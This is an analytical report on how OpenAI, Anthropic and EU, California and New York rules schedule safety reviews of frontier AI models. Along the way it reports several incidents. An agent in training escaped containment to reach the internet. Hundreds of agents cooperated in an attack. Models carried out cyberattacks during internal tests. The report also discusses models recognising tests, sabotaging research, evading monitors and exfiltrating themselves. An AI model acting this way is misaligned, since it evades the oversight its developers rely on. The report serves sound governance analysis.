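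According to the same post, OpenAI had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Banks risk a similar gap when they misjudge a model as immaterial.

Another reason for the pause was Astra, a model then in development. On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra was the first model to do so. The April 2025 framework had not specified safeguards for a Critical model, and it required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company had specified them. In August OpenAI let some Astra training continue under stricter requirements and kept much of the rest paused. That may have been a reasonable way to apply the rule, but OpenAI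 wrote the requirements and decided whether they were sufficient while its own models' training was on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the company as rewriting an outdated rulebook.

On September 20, an agent in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took about two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

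### Reviews from training to release

During that second pause, on September 28, OpenAI published guidelines that put a review at the start of the process. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about how risky something is. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers use them. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that AI developers cannot yet make theirs as rigorous as those in these industries, because each new level of capability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

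*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure most fully. The training team writes the safety case. Another employee then writes a dissent report, pointing out holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the team has to reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

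Suppose a team plans to train a model on tasks that 1,000 agents will work on together, but its safety case relies on tests of single agents. The employee writing the dissent points out that hundreds of agents cooperated in the Hugging Face attack, and the team replies that its agents will have no reason to do so. The head of safety is not convinced and vetoes the run until the team has tested groups of 50. This delays the run by three weeks, but the research head cannot outvote her.

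Under the Preparedness Framework, leadership could have ignored the same advice from the Safety Advisory Group, so the veto strengthens independent challenge, at least on paper. But everyone who holds it is still an OpenAI executive, and research progress is a main concern for two of the three positions named, so the head of safety's veto probably matters most.

The guidelines also make the leader of a training run personally responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI intends to consider this in performance reviews, which could help with the kind of incentive problem Krieger described at Meta. The board's safety committee should have access to the safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to check them.

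Someone may also find a new flaw that undermines a safety case, so OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every run that relies on the same argument. JPMorgan's validators had no such plan for the London Whale model.

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how reviews continue after training. The company now separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review each time the model moves from one to the next. The table groups these reviews with the September guidelines and the Preparedness Framework.

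| When | What reviewers consider | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Before a frontier training run starts or continues | Safety case, dissent report and the team's reply | Senior research and safety leaders, each with a veto |
| Before staff use the model in ordinary work | Tests of whether it behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it | Safety reviewers; the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision |
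| Before public release | Wider safety tests, warnings from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside testing | Safety reviewers and the Safety Advisory Group; leadership makes the final decision |
| After release | Signs of misuse, misbehaviour and failed safeguards | Investigators; the Safety Advisory Group settles disputes about disclosure |

The July failures most clearly showed the need for the review before staff use. When an employee tries a model in the company's internal version of ChatGPT, the model can reach the internet, Slack messages and OpenAI's source code, though the employee may see this as routine testing. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards the move to staff use as a major change in risk. Before that move, staff test the model for particular failures and replay records of earlier coding work to see how it tends to behave.

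OpenAI gives three reasons for being strict even earlier, during research. Models at that stage have not completed their safety training or reviews. Researchers use them in larger groups than customers do, and once set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. Training also involves so many actions that people don't see every one.

The company has also made it easier to stop a model. The September guidelines provide for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would not have helped on September 20, when a person began checking within minutes but the work was hard to stop. A central system can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher has not built a stop function into their own program.

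Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, whether or not it caused harm. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The company should also publish the findings of serious investigations and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. This could help with the shortage of incident reports that Bengio and colleagues describe, provided that OpenAI does not publish only the incidents that make its monitoring look good.

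### What the delays cost and what they bought

OpenAI has described the cost of its new security requirements only as "great cost and delays to frontier research". Of the two announced pauses, one lasted about two weeks and the other 11 days. OpenAI separately put its largest training run on hold. Monitoring is a continuing expense, which OpenAI estimated in August at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. That is a lot for a company whose rivals may spend less.

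Monitored use by staff can expose rare failures before a public release, which can justify the delay. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 20,000. A pre-deployment test of 2,000 sessions has less than a 10% chance of including at least one such failure. If 1,000 employees then use the model five times a day for ten working days, their 50,000 sessions have a 92% chance of including at least one. If the monitors recognise only half of the failures, the chance of catching at least one is still about 71%. A public release with ten million sessions a day would produce about 500 such failures on the first day.

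That information is well worth the two weeks. But the staff stage works only if employees use the model as customers will, and few engineers at OpenAI would think to ask it whether they should stop taking their medication. The staff stage also exposes the company's own code and messages to a model that may misbehave, so the earlier review has to limit who gets access and what the model can reach.

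The effect of the training pauses is harder to judge. They did not solve the problem, since another model reached the internet in September despite the work in August. The September incident was much smaller, and OpenAI's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes. In July, the company began treating the matter as a security incident only the day after an internal service had become unstable and stopped. Some of the difference may be luck, since one agent asking a chatbot questions is a simpler problem than hundreds cooperating in an attack. Still, the company had spent August trying to speed up detection.

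Reviewers also have less evidence before training than before release. The model does not yet exist in its final form, so a safety case has to rest on predictions of what the model will learn to do. Reviewers will sometimes approve a run that goes wrong or delay one that would have been harmless. OpenAI could help outsiders judge whether the reviews have any effect by publishing how many safety cases its leaders have vetoed or sent back.

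## Anthropic: checks on a fixed schedule

OpenAI reviews a model before it moves to the next stage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also runs checks at fixed intervals. It set the first intervals in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework that any developer adopted. By December 2025, nine of the 12 published frameworks covered the timing or frequency of testing, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

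Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. The changes to timing have mostly given staff more time between checks or made deadlines easier to meet. The company's reasons were usually sensible, but the intervals grew while AI progress was speeding up.

### From three months to six

Under the first version, Anthropic had to test for dangerous abilities whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the training methods use it. If a company doubles its computing power and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold and new tests are due.

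The three-month trigger covered improvements that this measure misses. After training a model, engineers keep refining it, give it new tools and find better ways to instruct it. These changes may make the model much better at finding security flaws without another large training run.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three months with six months of accumulated improvements. According to the changelog in the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had pushed teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also stopped fixing the tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold.

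Two revisions in 2025 did not change the intervals. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this system with regular Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all of Anthropic's released models and some internal ones.

| Version | What starts a check | Anthropic's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months | First version |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fourfold growth, or six months of improvements after training | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
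| 3.0, February 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months | More transparency and accountability |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but a report may describe the position up to 30 days before publication | Staff need not add last-minute changes to a long report |

The current policy also requires Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If staff use a model for two months before anyone decides that it is significantly riskier, the analysis can therefore appear three months after they started using it. The earlier trigger, fourfold growth in effective compute, was crude but left less room for argument than the word "significantly".

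### Three days late

With version 2.0, Anthropic also published a list of requirements it had not fully met in the policy's first year. The list is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

Staff finished the latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. They replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing a model's autonomy, although the policy, on one reading, required Anthropic to amend the text first. Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests could not show whether the model had the safety margin the policy required.

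Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. It began tracking the weaknesses in its tests, and it addressed the other three problems by changing the policy to lengthen the interval, clarify the wording about tasks and drop the fixed margin. The company deserves some credit for publishing the list, since outsiders probably wouldn't have noticed a three-day delay. But a company that writes its own rules can always fix a breach by loosening the rule, and here the longer interval mattered far more than the delay.

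The longer the interval between checks, the more a model's abilities can grow before the next one. An ability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 between three-month checks and 2.8 between six-month checks. Anthropic's policy gives an example with a similar pace, in which computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year. Effective compute therefore grows ninefold, doubling about every 3.8 months. If AI began to speed up its own development and the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. Anthropic uses these figures to define its terms, not as measurements, and effective compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

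| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in three months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| Growth in six months | 3 times | 9 times |
| Growth in seven months | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Time to grow fourfold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time to grow sixfold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

The table includes a seven-month row because a Risk Report can be 30 days out of date when it appears, and the next one may be six months away.

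At the ninefold rate, a three-day delay allows about 2% growth. Moving from three months to six raises the growth between checks from 1.7 times to 3 times, but better tests could justify the longer interval. Suppose hurried testing finds only 80% of what a model can do. By the next quarterly check, the model will have about 2.2 times the ability that staff measured, compared with 3 times after a thorough test and a six-month wait. On this measure, the longer interval is better only if hurried tests miss more than about 42% of a model's ability, and Anthropic thought it unlikely that its tests had missed a substantial amount. The calculation doesn't count the benefit of giving staff more time to design better tests for later models.

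The fourfold trigger would have shortened the interval between checks automatically as progress sped up. At the ninefold rate, it would rarely matter because six months would pass first, but at the 81-fold rate, it would require a check after less than four months. Anthropic therefore gave up a trigger that would have been most useful during rapid progress, which is the situation it now worries about most.

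The right interval also depends on how far a model is from being dangerous. The first version of the policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute, so that tests would give a warning well before a model reached a threshold. With that margin, a check every six months is soon enough if effective compute grows ninefold a year, but about a month too late if it grows 81-fold. But Anthropic concluded that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Without them, no one can show that an interval of three or six months is short enough.

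### Who writes and approves the reports

Version 2.0 introduced a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report, much like the ones OpenAI later adopted. A Risk Report now covers both subjects and must also explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and trusted outsiders usually comment as well. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. The officer is in charge of carrying out the policy, which includes approving decisions to develop or deploy models and interpreting the policy where it is unclear.

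The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, receive the report and the internal criticism after the two executives have approved it. Both bodies must also give approval, but only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway. This extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument very tempting.

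Anthropic's employees see more of the evidence than OpenAI's, who can ask for a summary. At least 200 people at Anthropic must receive the full Risk Report. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance received the full report. They now get a version with a few passages removed, because Anthropic wanted to limit access to its most sensitive information as the company grew.

Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. If an engineer discovers that someone has switched off the monitoring on a training run, she can tell the Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who does not report to the officer. The company must investigate promptly and protect her from retaliation. The board hears about such reports every quarter, and immediately if an investigation confirms a serious safety risk. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member.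 Since early 2026, employees have been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This review would detect an evaluation that was three days late, but it does not cover whether the company drew the right conclusion from the evaluation.

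### What became a goal

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic no longer makes that promise unconditionally.

The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still commits to publishing Risk Reports on schedule, following the governance rules and maintaining its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It recommends much more for the industry, including security that could withstand very well-resourced attackers once AI can automate AI research, but says it cannot promise to meet those recommendations alone.

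A Frontier Safety Roadmap sits between the two and lists Anthropic's own plans for better safeguards. The plans are public goals, "not hard commitments", and the company grades its progress on them. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two, by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching projects is a fairly easy goal to meet, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

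Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a model capable of automating AI research. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's protections are weaker. The company can also pause whenever it likes, as it clarified in April after readers found the wording unclear.

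Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". A researcher who had joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment, for example, could not get back the years spent there. Mowshowitz also saw flexibility as the basic principle of the new policy, which makes its text a weak guide to what the company will do.

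Anthropic replies that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) presented the new reports as improving transparency and accountability.

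The argument about rivals is serious, but it doesn't fully justify the timing, since Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen. OpenAI's exception for less careful rivals applies only after one has released a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise in advance. Still, the old promise was always voluntary, and Anthropic could have rewritten it as soon as it became hard to keep. Anthropic is at least more honest about that in the new text. Outsiders now get a regular explanation of the company's decisions, but they no longer have a rule they could accuse it of breaking.

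### Two risk reports and their reviewers

The first report under the new policy appeared in February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed the section on this risk with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. METR (2026) published the original review with an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as they had discussed. So the review had some effect, though it came out on May 8, more than two months after the report.

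The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), describes the situation on July 15. A large part of it concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend while they rely on it for sensitive work. Anthropic argues that its models probably cannot do much harm covertly, that the problems it knows about are unlikely to cause much harm, and that it is "very unlikely" that severe misalignment runs through a model's behaviour unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so a lot depends on the claim that it does not exist.

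Anthropic supports that claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately tried to train models badly, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It judges that each kind alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. But Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, both the tests of current models and the reassuring experience with earlier ones could be misleading.

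The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well find errors in the argument, but it can hardly be an independent check on whether Claude is safe.

Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It did so partly because three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic's 186-page report also covered two unreleased models more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Staff were already using the stronger of the two heavily, so a review tied only to public releases would not have covered it.

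The most embarrassing disclosure was that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 11 months in conversations with contractors who gave feedback on its models. These filters, called classifiers, automatically check what people ask a model and what it answers, and block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that there were 133 million such exchanges and that Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict. Eleven months is nearly twice the longest interval in the policy, so at least one scheduled assessment probably took place while the filters were off. A report on how safeguards work will miss any route that has none, unless someone first lists every route by which people reach the models. The retailer's inventory served the same purpose when it revealed the forgotten complaint summariser.

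METR reviewed the August report twice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

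With the greater access, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this assessment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5, nearly four months after the date Anthropic's report described. At the ninefold rate in Anthropic's example, effective compute would almost have doubled in that time. An early warning is much less useful when outsiders learn of it that late.

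METR also published a wider study that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be true, and METR was allowed to disclose the removal. Readers still have to trust conclusions drawn from evidence that METR itself thought was open to several interpretations.

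Anthropic arranged more outside review than its policy requires. A full outside review is compulsory only if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand a review since April, but Zvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. When a review is compulsory, the outside reviewers receive the report after executives have approved it and within a week of the board receiving it. They then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to get the full review before the board and the trust consider a report, which would bring the review closer to being a condition of approval.

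### The delays of November 2026

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The article does not give separate numbers for the two companies, so it is hard to tell how common these views were at Anthropic.

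The formal channel for reporting breaches would not have helped these employees much. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has no breach to report if the company is following its policy. Staff can criticise a draft Risk Report, but the next one may be months away.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe" and said Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Six days later, on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described the company's voluntary measures, including three separate delays that some news reports conflated.

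Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause was to last until the company had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei wrote that these classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

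The third delay postponed the start of the next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), no incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said the company made it "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The delay would continue if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

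None of these decisions came from the schedule, since the next report after August's was not due until mid-February. The policy requires a delay in two situations, and neither seems to have applied. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that none had a clear lead, and few people would claim that every rival had contained the risk.

The routine probably contributed most to the release pause. Staff have to test a classifier against some standard before launch to find that it falls short, and the policy already committed Anthropic to keeping its filters at least as strong as an earlier version. The August disclosure about contractors may also have drawn attention to weaknesses in the filters. The limits on staff use also seem to have come from a review, since the August report describes a process for reviewing models before internal deployment.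 In both cases, though, the company's leaders had to decide that the evidence was bad enough to justify the disruption.

The training delay seems to have been almost entirely a matter of judgment. Amodei had argued for a slower pace that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because he thought AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. The delay was probably the one the spokesperson had already mentioned, in which case the Axios article cannot have prompted it. Pressure from staff may still have played a part before the article appeared.

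Relying on leaders' judgment has advantages here. They could act on a general worry about security before any test had failed, and they could assign staff to support the decision. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. But leaders can also choose to end the delay. They plan to review it in January, with no published standard that must be met before it ends. Financial incentives may not always be so favourable either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, and a delay would be harder to maintain if they fell 20%.

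Amodei also announced one new fixed waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry when a model is significantly more powerful. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagined six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely powerful AI, and calculated that the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought the essay was a step in the right direction but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments sought an international agreement.

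A two-week wait is too short to slow the field much, but it could be long enough to test a model before thousands of copies start working on its successor. The wait would be more useful if the model had to pass those tests before the work began, which the plan as announced does not require.

The February Risk Report should clarify how Anthropic reached its November decisions. Anthropic's policy requires it to explain how it decided to deploy riskier models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. It has no similar duty to explain why it ended a pause.

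## Laws that set a schedule for risk checks

Anthropic decided that three months between tests was too short and changed its own policy to allow six. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since put some of the same checks into rules that a frontier developer cannot relax by itself. All three sets of rules build on the frontier safety frameworks that large developers had already published, and add deadlines, a government office that receives the documents, and penalties.

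### Who must write what, and by when

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that stem from a model's most powerful capabilities. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, describes one way to meet them, and its safety and security chapter contains the timetable for risk checks. Developers can comply in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under the *Code of Practice* (2025), following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

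The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be five to 15, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each signatory writes a framework that sets out its risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier and who is responsible for them. It also writes a model report for each model and commits to developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The company chooses its own criteria for "acceptable" but has to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

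California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). These developers must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, security and the use of outside evaluators. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments. Staff who work on these risks can report dangers anonymously inside the company, which must give them monthly updates on its investigation.

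New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended law closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office and pay a share of its costs.

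| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Documents | Framework and model reports, sent to the AI Office | Public framework; public report with each new model | As in California, plus a disclosure statement |
| Regular review | Framework every 12 months; reports on the most capable models every six months | Framework every year | Framework every year; disclosure statement every two years |
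| Internal deployment | Covered in the framework and model report | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the state office must agree to any other schedule |
| Incident reports | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
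| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, while California's maximum equals about 26 minutes of that revenue. A company worried about SB 53 is therefore probably more concerned about a public lawsuit by the attorney general than about the money. The EU fine applies to breaches of the Act, so a signatory that misses a date in the Code would not automatically be fined.

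The state laws also require less of the routine itself. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that California and New York require a company to describe its risk practices and follow them but set no minimum standard for the framework, so a company with a weak one can comply fully.

### One model on the EU timetable

A hypothetical developer notifies the Commission on January 11, 2027, that Larch, a model it is building, will count as a model with systemic risk. The developer must approve its framework internally by February 8 or two weeks before release, whichever comes first. It must then send the AI Office the full text within five business days.

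The framework must state when the company will run lighter checks during development, but the Code lets the company choose the trigger points. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which any developer may copy, suggests a check whenever effective compute doubles and after each phase of later training. It also suggests one before new teams get access, before the model gets new tools, and before it runs significant internal operations. Larch's developer adopts this list. METR doesn't claim that its text would reduce risks to an acceptable level, and it leaves a blank where the company must justify its trigger points. A company that copies the list without working out that justification misses the most useful part of the exercise.

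Staff start using Larch on February 23, six weeks before its planned release on April 6. By then the company must have completed a full assessment that considers at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In the cyber tests, Larch completes 20% of a set of hard hacking tasks. The next risk tier begins at 50%, but the company sets its limit at 35% to leave a safety margin.

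In the model report, the company explains why it considers this risk acceptable and what would change its mind, such as a score above 35%. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can interpret the scores. The office must have access to the report by the release date. If it considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days, until April 27, for the full one. The company can release Larch without the office's approval and before anyone there has read the report.

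In May the company trains Larch further on long programming tasks, and its score on the hacking tasks rises to 38%. Because this is a deliberate change, the company has to finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. It restricts the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers and tests the restriction. The launch moves from June 14 to July 5. If customers had caused the increase by connecting Larch to a new tool, the company would have had to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time", which could mean a week or three months.

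The next six-month update is due in early January 2028. The company plans to release a stronger model on January 24, so it skips the update under the exemption for models that it will surpass within a month. The release is then delayed until March, and the exemption no longer applies. The Code doesn't set a new date for the missing update, so someone at the company has to notice and restart the review. By April the company must also have assessed whether it followed its own framework and listed any lapses, much as Anthropic did voluntarily in 2024.

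On February 7, 2028, the company learns that criminals have used Larch to break into a hospital's computers. It has five days to send the AI Office an initial report. If the attack had seriously disrupted a power network, the company would have had two days. The period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also consider whether the break-in undermines the reasoning in Larch's model report.

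The same break-in would probably not require a report in California or New York. Their shared definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, as the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) sets out, but neither deadline applies to an event outside the definition.

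### The weeks when only staff have the model

For six weeks, only the people who built Larch and their colleagues used it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, had a similar start. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff could use an early version from February 24, 2026, and that Anthropic announced the model on April 7. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months.

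An internal model is usually more capable than anything the company sells. It may also be able to reach training systems, security controls and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and are what a thief would need to copy it. Some staff use versions without the usual safety filters, and outsiders have had little or no chance to test the model. Delaney and colleagues worry that the model could act on its own or that an employee or contractor could misuse it. Either could steal the weights, help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or sabotage research. Sabotage is especially hard to undo if the model is helping to train its successor, because the successor may inherit the damage.

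California and New York require a large developer to explain how it manages these risks and how it reviews them before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively". The public report that comes with a new model isn't required during internal use before release, because both states define deployment as making a model available to a third party. The state would have to rely on the confidential summaries, which are normally due every three months. If staff use a model for six weeks before release, starting at a random point in a 91-day cycle, the chance that a summary comes due in that time is 42 ÷ 91, or 46%, so more than half the time the state would receive nothing about that use before release.

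The EU's position on internal use is less clear. The Code's definition of "use" includes the developer's own use, and signatories agree to protect against insiders, including models that try to copy themselves out of the company. A model report must also describe how staff have used a model to develop or evaluate others, but the report is due only when the company puts the model on the market. Delaney and colleagues write that the AI Act does not explicitly settle whether it covers internal use, which matters most for a model the company never intends to sell.

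They propose a better trigger. A developer would ask whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. If so, and if the previous safety argument no longer holds, the developer would send the regulator a new one within 14 days. For Larch, that would mean March 9, four weeks before release. The developer would still report quarterly, because many small changes can add up to a much riskier system.

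A useful report would cover a model's means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Suppose Larch's developer tests for motive by giving the model 400 chances to misuse its access while it appears to be unwatched, and it does so three times. To test for opportunity, the company plants examples of sabotage in the model's work, and its monitoring software catches 80% of them. If the model gets 10,000 such chances a week in real work, and the tests reflect how it behaves there, it would misuse about 75 of them and the software would miss about 15 of those. A regulator can make that calculation only if the company reports the misuse rate, the detection rate and the weekly number of chances.

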